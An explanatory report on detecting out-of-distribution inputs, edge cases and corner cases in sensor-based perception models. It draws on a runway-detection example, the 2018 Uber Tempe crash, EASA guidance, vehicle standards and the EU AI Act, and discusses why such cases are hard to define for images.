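# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs, edge cases and corner cases as a safety requirement for machine-learning models on sensor data

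## What are out-of-distribution inputs, edge cases and corner cases?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the data used to train a machine-learning model. For example, a photograph of a foggy scene may be OOD for a model trained only on photographs taken in clear weather. Edge cases and corner cases are rare situations within the conditions that the designers planned for. All of these matter for safety because a model returns an answer for unusual inputs just as it does for ordinary ones, and a wrong answer in a car or an aircraft can be fatal. Safety guidance therefore calls for developers to detect such inputs.

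On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running an automated driving system built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. After each switch it ignored her earlier movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the neighbouring lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's distraction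 by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. The car was within its stated operating conditions. It was on a mapped test route and a dry road, travelling just under its 45 mph limit, and Uber allowed testing at night.

### Why a model answers every input

A perception model is software that turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as "bicycle" or "runway in this rectangle". A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples, so nobody writes its rules by hand.

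A machine-learning model receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 12,288 numbers. Images are called "high-dimensional" because each of these numbers is a dimension along which they can differ. If every value runs from 0 to 255, the number of possible images has 29,593 digits. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) generated runway images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels for training landing systems, and each of those images has over three million dimensions. Any training set therefore covers only a tiny fraction of the possible images.

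A classifier, the simplest kind of perception model, picks one class from a fixed list. It computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into shares with the softmax function:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The shares are positive and sum to 1. Raw scores of 8, 2 and 1 for "runway", "road" and "river" become 99.7%, 0.2% and 0.1%. The formula uses only the raw scores, so a photograph of a giraffe that produced the same scores would also be classified as a runway with 99.7% confidence. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) describes this as a closed-world assumption, in which there is no "none of the above" and every input must be assigned to one of the classes.

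Classifiers report high confidence even on ordinary images. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a ten-class image classifier averaged 98.1% confidence on 1,000 images and got 92.4% of them right. In *ADS-C* (2026), the median confidence on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, exceeded 99.999%. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026), a paper on medical text, lists several reasons why unfamiliar inputs can score just as high. Confidence can keep rising as inputs move away from the training examples. Quite different inputs can also produce nearly the same values in the model's last layer, so later steps can't tell them apart. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects warnings from 2016 onwards that people misread softmax output as the model's confidence.

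A model that locates objects, like the runway model below, proposes boxes and discards those with low confidence, so it can return no boxes. But an empty result amounts to the answer that there is no runway.

### Three sets of inputs

In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe a system that uses a camera in an aircraft's nose to find the runway during landing. A model draws a box around the runway, a second step finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and a third uses ordinary geometry to calculate the aircraft's position from the corners. In *LARD*, Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) released an open collection of mostly synthetic runway images for training, together with some labelled footage of real landings. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier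 and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for the box-drawing step and used it to separate three sets of inputs that engineers easily confuse.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated operating conditions, as parameters with ranges and distributions, in which the model should work. For the runway model, six parameters describe the aircraft's position and attitude:

- distance along the track: 0.08 to 3 nautical miles
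- descent angle: 2.2° to 3.8°
- sideways angle from the centreline: up to 4° either way
- yaw and roll: up to 10° either way
- pitch: from 8° nose-down to level

The runway must also have standard markings and be fully visible, and the aircraft must be inside the approach cone of that runway only. The landing must take place in clear daylight.

In-distribution inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. The model scope is the set of inputs on which a model is correct. Nobody can specify this set in advance, because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible image.

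Three imagined images show how independent these sets are:

- Inside the ODD only: a clear-day approach, every angle in range, to a runway on a white salt flat. No training airport looked like this, and the model misses the runway.
- In-distribution only: an approach with 14° of roll, past the 10° limit. The training set happened to contain many such images, and the model nonetheless draws its box around a taxiway.
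- In the model scope only: an approach in dense fog, which the ODD excludes and the training set lacked. The model finds the runway anyway.

Each image belongs to one set and to neither of the others, so an image in one set need not be in another. Dario and colleagues, for example, found that only 64% of the runway collection's 12,212 synthetic training images lay inside the landing cone. They removed the others, but a team that had not checked would have had thousands of in-distribution images outside its ODD. In their heaviest simulated fog, the model was still correct on about 71% of the images. Bougacha and colleagues used a somewhat different ODD and found that a model trained only on runways inside it detected 4,632 of the 8,178 runways just outside it.

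Errors where the ODD overlaps the training distribution are more worrying for safety, because one would expect the model to be reliable there. In the nominal test by Dario and colleagues, 12.7% of the images passed both a check on the landing cone and a check on similarity to the training data, yet the model misread them. The similarity check was crude, covering only four properties, including brightness and saturation, so some of those images may in fact have been unusual. A better check would lower the figure, but probably not to zero, because models also make errors on ordinary images.

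### EASA's definitions

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines terms for these inputs in its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper that anticipates future rules. EASA uses "AI/ML constituent" to mean the part of a system that contains the model.

| Term | EASA's definition | Runway example |
|---|---|---|
| Edge case | A situation that is rare on a given ODD parameter: "low representation of the associated value in the distribution for that parameter" | 9.5° of roll, inside the 10° limit but rare |
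| Corner case | A situation that, for at least two ODD parameters, "occurs rarely on all of these parameters" | 9.5° of roll with the aircraft 3.9° off the centreline |
| Infeasible corner case | A rare combination of values that the intended function does not cover, which puts it beyond the ODD | 25° of roll 300 m before the start of the runway |
| Outlier | Data "outside the range of at least one AI/ML constituent ODD parameter" | A descent angle of 5°, where the range ends at 3.8° |
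| Novelty | Data inside the ODD as written that "should have been considered outside the ODD", had it included a missing parameter | A wet runway that mirrors the sky after the rain has passed, with no parameter for the state of the surface |
| Out-of-distribution data | Data "sampled from a different distribution than the one of the training data set" | A clear, well-aligned approach in satellite imagery, when all training images came from one flight simulator |

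The infeasible corner case seems to be inside the ranges and outside the ODD at once because EASA lets the range of one parameter depend on the value of another. For example, the cone that Bougacha and colleagues use allows 30° of roll when the aircraft is more than 4,500 m out, but only 10° within the last 2,500 m. A roll of 25° and a distance of 300 m are each acceptable on some part of the approach, but the combination is not.

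Most of these terms compare an input with the ODD, and only OOD compares it with the training data. An edge case that is well represented in the training images is therefore in-distribution, while a routine approach can be OOD if the training images came from a different source. The case in the last row of the table is a real difficulty. Bougacha and colleagues trained a model only on images from the X-Plane simulator, and it did well on X-Plane images but poorly on images from every other source. To use the ODD terms, someone must also be able to list the parameters and their distributions, which is easy for roll but much harder for the content of an image.

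Other authors define these terms differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses OOD as an umbrella term for outliers, novelties and anomalies. Its example is a traffic-sign reader in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, a rare European sign may have had too few training images, and the model may have failed to learn a third sign because of its training settings. The paper counts all three as OOD. Dario and colleagues, by contrast, reserve the term for inputs that are unlike the training data but still inside the ODD. Two papers that report "OOD detection" may therefore have tested for different things.

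### Covariate and semantic shift

Inputs can differ from the training data in how they look or in what they contain. A covariate shift changes how inputs look but not what they mean. In Hodge and colleagues' notation, where x is the input and y is its correct label, the distribution p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Faulty sensors and changes in the weather cause such shifts, as do training sets that under-represent situations too dangerous or costly to record. The effect on the model varies widely. The runway model that handled most of the fog was wrong on 81.6% of images under the heaviest simulated noise, compared with 20.2% of uncorrupted ones.

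A semantic shift changes the content, either by introducing a new kind of object or by giving a familiar one an unfamiliar attribute. Suppose an airport closes a runway and paints a large cross on it. Nearly every pixel looks the same as before, but the correct response is now the opposite. A rule based on brightness or contrast will probably detect the fog but miss the cross, which is why Dario and colleagues consider semantic shifts harder to detect. Detecting them requires a method that can interpret what is in the picture.

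### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A detector here is a rule that scores how unusual each input is and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. It is separate from the object detector that finds the runway. The false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of unusual inputs that it lets through. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate but increases the miss rate. Uber's engineers had faced a similar trade-off. Because they feared false alarms, they made the car wait one second before any emergency braking, and that wait used up most of the last 1.2 seconds before the Tempe impact.

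Here are ten runway images with invented scores and a threshold of 0.50. "Normal" means in-distribution.

| Image | Kind | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon, runway centred | Normal | 0.05 | Passes |
| Clear morning | Normal | 0.11 | Passes |
| Clear, 3 nautical miles out | Normal | 0.18 | Passes |
| Clear, slight roll | Normal | 0.24 | Passes |
| Light haze | Unusual | 0.35 | Passes (miss) |
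| Clear, low sun | Normal | 0.42 | Passes |
| Closed runway with painted cross | Unusual | 0.55 | Flagged |
| Clear, pale fields around the runway | Normal | 0.63 | Flagged (false alarm) |
| Smeared lens | Unusual | 0.71 | Flagged |
| Dense fog | Unusual | 0.88 | Flagged |

The detector flags one of six normal images, a false alarm rate of 17%, and misses one of four unusual ones, a miss rate of 25%. Both rates depend on the threshold, so researchers usually report two other measures.

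AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random unusual input as more unusual than a random normal one. For example, four unusual and six normal images make 24 pairs, and if the unusual image has the higher score in 21 of them, the AUROC is 87.5%. Random guessing gives 50%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how a detector will perform at a particular threshold.

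FPR95 is the miss rate when the threshold is set so that 95% of normal inputs pass. With only six normal images, all six have to pass, which puts the threshold just above 0.63. The haze and the closed runway then also pass, so the FPR95 is 50%, even though the same ten scores give a respectable AUROC.

FPR stands for "false positive rate", but papers differ on which class they call positive. FPR95 as used above treats normal inputs as positive, so a false positive is an unusual input that the detector misses. Dario and colleagues count a rejected input as positive, so for them a false positive is a false alarm. If a paper treats unusual inputs as positive, its FPR95 is the false alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of unusual inputs. For the ten images above, the same scores would then give an FPR95 of 33% instead of 50%.

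## Which safety rules ask for detection, and what do they ask?

For aircraft, the main text is the concept paper that supplied the definitions of edge cases, corner cases and outliers. EASA (2024) published Issue 02 of the paper in March 2024 as guidance, which is not legally binding but shows companies what the agency expects to ask before it approves a machine-learning system. It covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that take decisions or actions under a person's oversight (Level 2). The runway system would be Level 1 if it only showed the pilots their position, and Level 2 if it steered the aircraft while they supervised.

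Most of the paper consists of numbered objectives for "the applicant", the company seeking approval. For many of these objectives, EASA adds "anticipated" means of compliance, which are ways of meeting the objective that it expects to accept.

### EASA's objectives for development

Under Objective DA-02, the applicant should document the requirements for the part of the system that contains the model. The operational requirements should include monitoring of the ODD and performance, data recording, and "detection of OoD input data". DA-02 doesn't specify which unusual inputs the system should detect, how many it may miss, or what should happen after it flags one.

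A runway team could therefore satisfy the wording of DA-02 with either "the system shall detect OOD images" or a requirement that the system flag at least 99% of images taken in fog below a stated visibility. Objective DA-07 gives some protection against the vaguer version, because it requires the applicant to validate every requirement, and a reviewer would struggle to call that version complete.

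Under Objective DA-03, the applicant should define the parameters of the ODD and trace them to the operating conditions of the wider system. Some parameters may belong to the sensor, such as the brightness and contrast of a camera image or the blur that vibration causes. The model's ranges can also be narrower than the wider system's. For example, an aircraft may be allowed to land in fog while its camera model is designed only for clear daylight, in which case something has to detect the fog.

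The means of compliance for DA-03 list the kinds of data that deserve "particular attention" while the team trains the model:

- nominal data, which the team should define
- edge cases and corner cases, which it should identify to prepare for work on the model's stability
- infeasible corner cases, which it should define
- inliers (erroneous values that look ordinary), which it should detect and remove
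- novelties, which it should detect and manage
- outliers, which it should define so that it can detect and manage them

This is mostly work on datasets, done before the system flies. Suppose the runway team finds only 40 training images with more than 9° of roll. It can collect more or lower the roll limit. Novelties are harder because the relevant parameter is missing from the list. The team might notice that the model fails on wet runways, add surface condition as a parameter, and decide which surfaces to allow.

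EASA relies largely on subject matter experts to find parameters that the team has missed. Under DA-07, they should review whether the list of parameters is complete, including those described in words, such as the weather. The paper also allows a team to stop refining the ODD once the model meets some of its performance requirements. That is practical, but the team can't discover a missing condition from good results on images that don't contain it.

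### EASA's objectives for operation

Another group of objectives concerns the system in use. EXP-04 asks for an indication of confidence in the model's output, based on measurements or on an estimate of uncertainty. Softmax shares on their own would be a weak answer, given how high they run even on images that a classifier gets wrong. Three monitoring objectives follow:

- EXP-05: the system should be able to monitor whether its inputs are within the ODD, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution".
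- EXP-06: it should be able to monitor whether its outputs are within the specified performance boundaries.
- EXP-07: it should be able to monitor whether its confidence is within the specified level.

The range check in EXP-05 works on one image at a time if the system can measure the parameter. The runway system could take roll and pitch from the aircraft's instruments, but it would have to judge fog from the image or from a weather report. The distribution check needs many images. A single landing approach with 9.5° of roll is an edge case, but if a third of a month's approaches had that much roll, the distribution would no longer match the one in the ODD, even though every image would still be in range.

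EXP-06 poses a different problem because nobody knows the correct answer during the landing. A team would need a substitute, such as comparing the position calculated from the camera with the position from satellite navigation. EASA also asks applicants to record all these monitoring results so that they can study them after the flight.

Under EXP-05, inputs are compared with the operational design domain, whereas DA-02 calls for detecting inputs that differ from the training data. The X-Plane model of Bougacha and colleagues did poorly on images from other sources. Such images could pass every check on roll, pitch and distance, and so could a novelty. Monitoring for low confidence under EXP-07 might detect either, but not reliably. Without DA-02's brief mention of out-of-distribution data, a developer could meet the monitoring objectives and still not check whether an image resembles the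 training set.

### Where the aviation rules stand in late 2026

EASA leaves much of the detail to industry standards. In its means of compliance for DA-03, it expects such standards to shape how ODD parameters are defined. Its means of compliance for data quality mention a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE. Since 2019, that committee has been writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

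The standard still appears to be unpublished. The committee's August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target and reported about 1,800 comments on a first ballot. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved the target to the third quarter of 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

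According to SAE International and EUROCAE, its first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment. The draft also excludes the most critical functions, those at development assurance levels A and B. Aviation engineers assign these levels by the consequences of failure, from A for the most severe to E for none. EUROCAE explains, in connection with another standard, that a function whose failure would be catastrophic needs level A on a large passenger aircraft but may need only level C on many small ones. A runway system that steers the landing might therefore be covered on a light aircraft but not on an airliner.

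EASA has also begun to turn its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a set of "detailed specifications" for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). The consultation ran until March 2026. The proposal refers to the draft of ED-324, so a delay to that standard could also affect the rules.

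NPA 2025-07 sets out a general framework. A second notice, planned for 2026, would apply that framework to the regulations for each area of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In its conference paper, EASA does not mention the second notice or a formal opinion, the document it normally uses to recommend binding rules to the European Commission. Binding aviation rules on OOD detection therefore still seem some way off.

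In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of its guidance, open for comment until 12 August. It adds advanced automation (Level 3), in which the human user may be remote or absent, and further techniques such as reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. Detection matters more at Level 3 because there may be no pilot in the cockpit to notice an error such as a box drawn around a taxiway.

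### Road vehicles

ISO 21448 (2022), one of several voluntary standards for carmakers, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning safety from hazards that arise even though no component has failed. In the Tempe crash, for example, the radar detected the woman and the software handled her changing labels as designed, but the design was inadequate for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

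The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| Hazardous | Area 2 | Area 3 |

Developers should shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. They shrink area 2 by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. For area 3, they must first discover the scenarios, for instance through long road tests or randomised simulation. Each manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and its own testing targets.

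A detector can help with area 3 by picking unusual images out of thousands of hours of driving for engineers to examine, but ISO 21448 doesn't require one. In the standard, "unknown" means unknown to the developers, not absent from the training data. Pedestrians away from crosswalks could appear in thousands of training images, which would make them in-distribution, and the engineers could still forget to plan for them.

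ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It deals with weaknesses that come from the training data and the model itself, and asks for evidence of safety before release and monitoring afterwards. A detector is one measure a developer might choose.

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires the developer to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe, but it sets no pass mark for safety. The argument must cover what happens when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in. The developer must also define indicators that would show, once the vehicle is in use, that an assumption in the argument was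 wrong.

United Nations vehicle regulations are binding in the countries that apply them, which do not include the United States. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver attends to something else. The system must recognise every situation in which it has to hand control back to the driver, and the manufacturer must declare the types of situation. The system must also have a strategy for conditions that shorten the range of its sensors, such as poor visibility. The regulation sets some numerical requirements, such as a forward detection range of at least 46 metres for a system limited to 60 km/h, but none for recognising unfamiliar inputs.

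A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems went to the UN's vehicle-rules forum in 2026. Its draft requires a safety case, a safety management system at the manufacturer and reporting from vehicles in service. It also requires the driving system to recognise when it is reaching the limits of its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to operate in. The EU already has a similar rule for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426. Its indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation applies to the whole vehicle, so a manufacturer would have to work out how many unusual images the perception model may miss.

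### The EU AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding, and it has its strictest technical requirements for "high-risk" systems. Four of its articles bear on unusual inputs:

- Article 9 requires providers to manage known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".
- Article 14 requires a design that lets human overseers watch for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance".
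- Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment.
- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime.

None of them mentions OOD inputs. Recital 75, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, comes closest by suggesting mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it meets certain anomalies or operates outside predetermined boundaries. A recital helps courts interpret the law but creates no duty of its own. Article 9 is also limited to foreseeable risks, which makes it hard to apply to inputs that nobody foresaw, although a provider can foresee that some such inputs will occur.

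The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The technology vendor IntuitionLabs reports that, under the amendments, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as identifying people from camera images at a distance, and from 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products.

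These duties do not apply directly to the runway system or to a self-driving car on either date. The Act leaves motor vehicles, civil aviation, trains, ships' equipment and farm vehicles to their own laws. When EU bodies write new technical rules under those laws, they must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. Article 108 sets this requirement for aviation, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to it.

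### The duties compared

| Text | Duty | Binding? | Detection of unusual inputs | Rate set for detection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, DA-02 | Write requirements for "detection of OoD input data" | No | Named | No |
| EASA, DA-03 (means of compliance) | Identify edge and corner cases; detect and manage novelties and outliers during development | No | Named | No |
| EASA, EXP-05 to EXP-07 | Be able to monitor inputs against the ODD, outputs against performance boundaries, and confidence | No | Named for inputs outside the ODD; implied for OOD inputs | No |
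| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Follow a development process for machine-learning parts of aircraft and ground systems | Not yet published | Open while in draft | Open while in draft |
| ISO 21448 | Reduce known and unknown hazardous scenarios to an acceptable risk | No | Implied | No; the developer sets risk targets |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Show that AI in the vehicle is acceptably safe, and monitor it after release | No | Implied, as one possible measure | No |
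| UL 4600 | Argue in a safety case that the vehicle is safe, including when it leaves its ODD | No | Named for leaving the ODD; implied for OOD inputs | No |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Recognise every situation that requires handing control to the driver | Yes, where countries apply it | Named for declared situations; implied for others | No |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Recognise the limits of the ODD; provide a safety case | Yes, where countries apply it, once in force | Named for ODD limits; implied for OOD inputs | No |
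| AI Act, Articles 9, 14, 15 and 72 | Manage foreseeable risks, allow human oversight, be resilient, monitor after sale | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028; only indirectly for cars and aircraft | Implied | No; the provider sets test thresholds |

Only EASA's guidance explicitly mentions OOD inputs, and it isn't binding. The binding vehicle rules concern the limits of the stated operating conditions. A system can stay within those limits and still misread an ordinary road when it uses a new type of camera. The AI Act's resilience requirement is broad enough to cover that case, but it applies to cars and aircraft only through rules that other bodies have yet to write.

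None of the published texts sets a miss rate or a false alarm rate for detection. If one runway team's detector caught 95% of foggy images and another's caught 40%, the wording of DA-02 would not distinguish between them. The applicant has to propose these rates and persuade the authority that they are good enough, which requires a way to set and test them.

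## Why are edge and corner cases hard to define for images and other sensor data?

A requirement to detect 95% of edge cases is testable only if people agree which inputs are edge cases. EASA's definitions compare an input with a list of parameters, so they work best when the inputs are parameters. If a model receives an altitude and an airspeed, engineers can plot how often each value occurs and mark the rare ones. A camera image arrives as pixels and a lidar scan as points in space, and neither comes with a list of parameters whose values engineers could count.

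### Choosing the parameters

EASA's guidance includes a worked example that resembles the runway system. Daedalean's Visual Landing System uses a camera in the aircraft's nose to find runways in daylight. Each image has 512 by 512 pixels with three values per pixel, or 786,432 numbers in total. For these images EASA lists six main operating parameters (altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather) and "at least" two more for the camera, brightness and contrast.

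Using pixels as the parameters would not work. Every pixel value lies between 0 and 255, so no image could be an outlier, not even random static. If each of the 786,432 values had a 1% chance of being rare, the average image would contain about 7,900 rare values, and almost any image would count as a corner case.

Someone therefore has to decide which properties of the scene matter. EASA notes that some parameters, especially in computer vision, need a "semantic approach", in which people define them by their meaning. Distance has an obvious scale, but weather has to be divided into categories, and experts can disagree about whether a snow shower in sunshine counts as "snow" or "clear".

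The applicant makes these choices, and they determine which inputs are rare:

- The reference population. Snow might lie on the runway in 0.5% of landings across Europe but in 30% of January landings in northern Norway.
- The width of the categories. EASA gives no cut-off for "low representation", so suppose a team chooses 1%. If it divides roll into 10 equally common ranges, each contains 10% of landings and no roll is rare. If it divides the same data into 200 equally common ranges, each contains 0.5% and every roll is rare.
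- Overlap between parameters. At 3 nautical miles, an aircraft on a 3.8° descent is about 370 metres above the runway, compared with 290 metres on a normal 3° descent. Both its glide slope and its altitude are unusual, which makes the image a corner case. If the team deletes altitude from the list, the same image becomes an edge case.

### What happens as the list grows

A short list of parameters leaves things out, so a cautious team might keep adding to it. But suppose each parameter takes a rare value 1% of the time, independently of the others. With n parameters, the share of inputs that have at least one rare value is

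1 − 0.99^n

and the share with at least two is

1 − 0.99^n − n × 0.01 × 0.99^(n−1)

The second formula also subtracts the inputs with exactly one rare value.

| Parameters | Edge cases (at least one rare value) | Corner cases (at least two) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.9% | 0.15% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 87% | 60% |

With 200 parameters, most inputs are edge cases. The team could bring edge cases back down to 18% of inputs by lowering the cut-off for each parameter to 0.1%. But a value that rare would appear in only about 12 of the 12,212 synthetic training images in the open runway collection, too few to estimate its frequency well or to teach a model much about it.

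The number of combinations grows much faster. If a team divides each of 20 parameters into five ranges, there are 5^20, or about 95 trillion, combinations. A camera recording 30 images a second would need about 100,000 years to capture one image of each. Even six parameters give 15,625 combinations, more than the number of images in that training set. Covering every pair of values is more realistic, because 20 parameters have 4,750 such pairs and each image covers 190 of them. However, a model that handles every pair can still fail when three unusual conditions coincide.

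These percentages assume that the parameters are independent, but in real approaches they are not. Snow, a low sun and long shadows, for example, tend to occur together in winter. Suppose the 20 parameters form four independent groups of five, and the rare values within a group always occur together. Edge cases then fall from 18% to 3.9% of inputs, while corner cases rise from 1.7% to 3.9%, because every edge case is also a corner case.

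If the team knows only that each of the 20 values is rare 1% of the time, edge cases could make up between 1% and 20% of inputs. Corner cases could make up between 0% and 10%, because each has at least two rare values and the 20 rates add up to 20%. To narrow these ranges, the team has to count combinations in real flight data, because the separate distributions of the parameters don't determine how often rare values occur together.

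EASA counts a combination as a corner case only when each value is rare by itself. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), a survey, instead defines an edge case as having one extreme value and a corner case as a rare combination of individually normal values. Its example of a corner case is moderate rain on a curved road with dense traffic and sudden braking. If each of those four conditions occurred independently 10% of the time, all four would coincide 0.01% of the time. Two independent values that each occurred 1% of the time would coincide equally often. EASA's definitions classify that pair as a corner case but the four ordinary conditions as nominal data.

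The survey's definition covers combinations that EASA's misses, but it is far too broad if taken literally. If 20 independent parameters each have five equally common ranges, there are about 95 trillion equally rare combinations, so every image would be a corner case even though none of its individual values is rare.

### Novelties and the missing parameter

Novelties are the hardest category to define in advance, because a novelty depends on a parameter that nobody listed. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two inputs, altitude and Mach number. Mach number is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. The developers left out air temperature, and the model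 treats an aircraft that should be at Mach 0.3 as if it were at Mach 0.225. Both values are well inside the permitted range, so a range check would not detect the error.

If developers can overlook a parameter when the model has two inputs, they can easily overlook one when it has 786,432. The wet runway that mirrors the sky is one example. Others might be a new type of runway lighting, smoke from a distant fire, or a software update that changes how the camera sharpens its images.

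Kaakai and colleagues argue that monitoring in operation may be unable to detect novelties, because if a monitor could recognise such data, the developers would already have put the relevant property on the list. This is convincing for a monitor that checks only the listed parameters, but less so for a detector that compares whole images with the training data. Such a detector could flag the mirror-like runway even if nobody had thought of surface condition, though an engineer would still have to examine the image and work out what was missing from the list. Kaakai and colleagues also allow that an impossible output, such as a runway position several kilometres from any airport, may reveal a novelty.

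Once a team has found the missing parameter and added it to the ODD, similar inputs become outliers. A test set of known novelties therefore contains only conditions the team already understands, so a good result on it is weak evidence about other conditions.

The opposite mistake is to define the input range too narrowly. Kaakai and colleagues describe a take-off model with an upper limit of Mach 0.4, which heavy cargo aircraft often exceed. If the developers meant the model to cover cargo aircraft, those take-offs are outliers only because the limit is too low.

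### Rival definitions

Researchers have proposed several other definitions, most of them for cars. They differ mainly in what they compare an input with.

#### The limits of the ODD

EASA defines edge and corner cases by rare values, whereas Kaakai and colleagues define them by extreme ones. In their definition, an edge case has exactly one parameter at the minimum or maximum of its range. They define a corner case as having "at least one" parameter at a limit, which would include every edge case, but all their examples of corner cases have two.

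Extreme values can be common. The example model's ranges start at Mach 0 and sea level, so an aircraft waiting to depart from a sea-level airport is a corner case, even though every take-off begins at Mach 0. A value in the middle of its range can also be rare, as with a noon landing at an airport whose flights cluster in the morning and evening. And this definition can't classify inputs by a parameter such as "dry, wet or snowy", which has no minimum or maximum.

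The label also depends on which part of the system the team is considering. In the same example, the developers had too little data from airports below sea level, so they limited the model to altitudes of zero feet and above. The larger component that contains the model covers altitudes down to −1,300 feet. A take-off at Mach 0.4 and −1,300 feet is therefore an outlier for the model but a corner case for the component.

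Kaakai and colleagues intended their terms for the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard. If the published version keeps them, aviation engineers will find "edge case" defined differently in the standard and in EASA's current guidance.

#### Normal conditions in the world

Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, proposed an early definition of a corner case in video from a moving car: a "non-predictable relevant object/class in a relevant location". A cow on the runway would qualify, but fog would not, because it isn't an object. The definition also leaves people to decide what is predictable and relevant.

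In *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021) adopt that definition but sort corner cases into five levels, which cover much more than objects. They order the levels by how hard detection should be in theory, starting with the easiest.

| Level | What is unusual | Road example | Runway equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The sensor's readings, in part or all of the image | A setting sun blinds the camera | An insect on the lens |
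| Domain | The general appearance of the surroundings | Piles of snow along the street | An airport in a desert |
| Object | An unfamiliar object | A bear in the street | A hot-air balloon on the runway |
| Scene | Familiar objects in unusual places or numbers | A fallen tree on the road | An aircraft parked across the runway |
| Scenario | A pattern over several images | A person steps out from behind a trailer | A truck drives onto the runway during the approach |

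These levels help with planning tests, because a team can check whether it has examples of each. The MLEAP consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024), from an EASA-commissioned research project on approving machine-learning systems, similarly suggests that the levels can help characterise a system's robustness and may be linked to the definition of the ODD.

The weakness of these levels is that they rest on examples of what people find unusual, which may have little to do with a particular model. For example, Breitenstein and colleagues list a rush-hour traffic jam as a scene-level anomaly, but Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) point out in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that some automated cars from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams.

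#### The training data

Schmidt and colleagues propose to compare inputs with the training data instead. For them, an image x with correct label y is a corner case if

P(x, y) ≈ 0

where P is the distribution of the training data. They distinguish semantic corner cases, where the label itself has almost no probability, from covariate ones, where the label is familiar but the image as a whole has almost no probability.

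Most of the older levels fit this scheme. Pixel and domain cases are covariate, and object cases are semantic. A familiar object in a strange place is harder to assign, because its category depends on the model as well as the data. Schmidt and colleagues say that it acts like an unknown object if the model has learned to rely on location, and otherwise is not a corner case.

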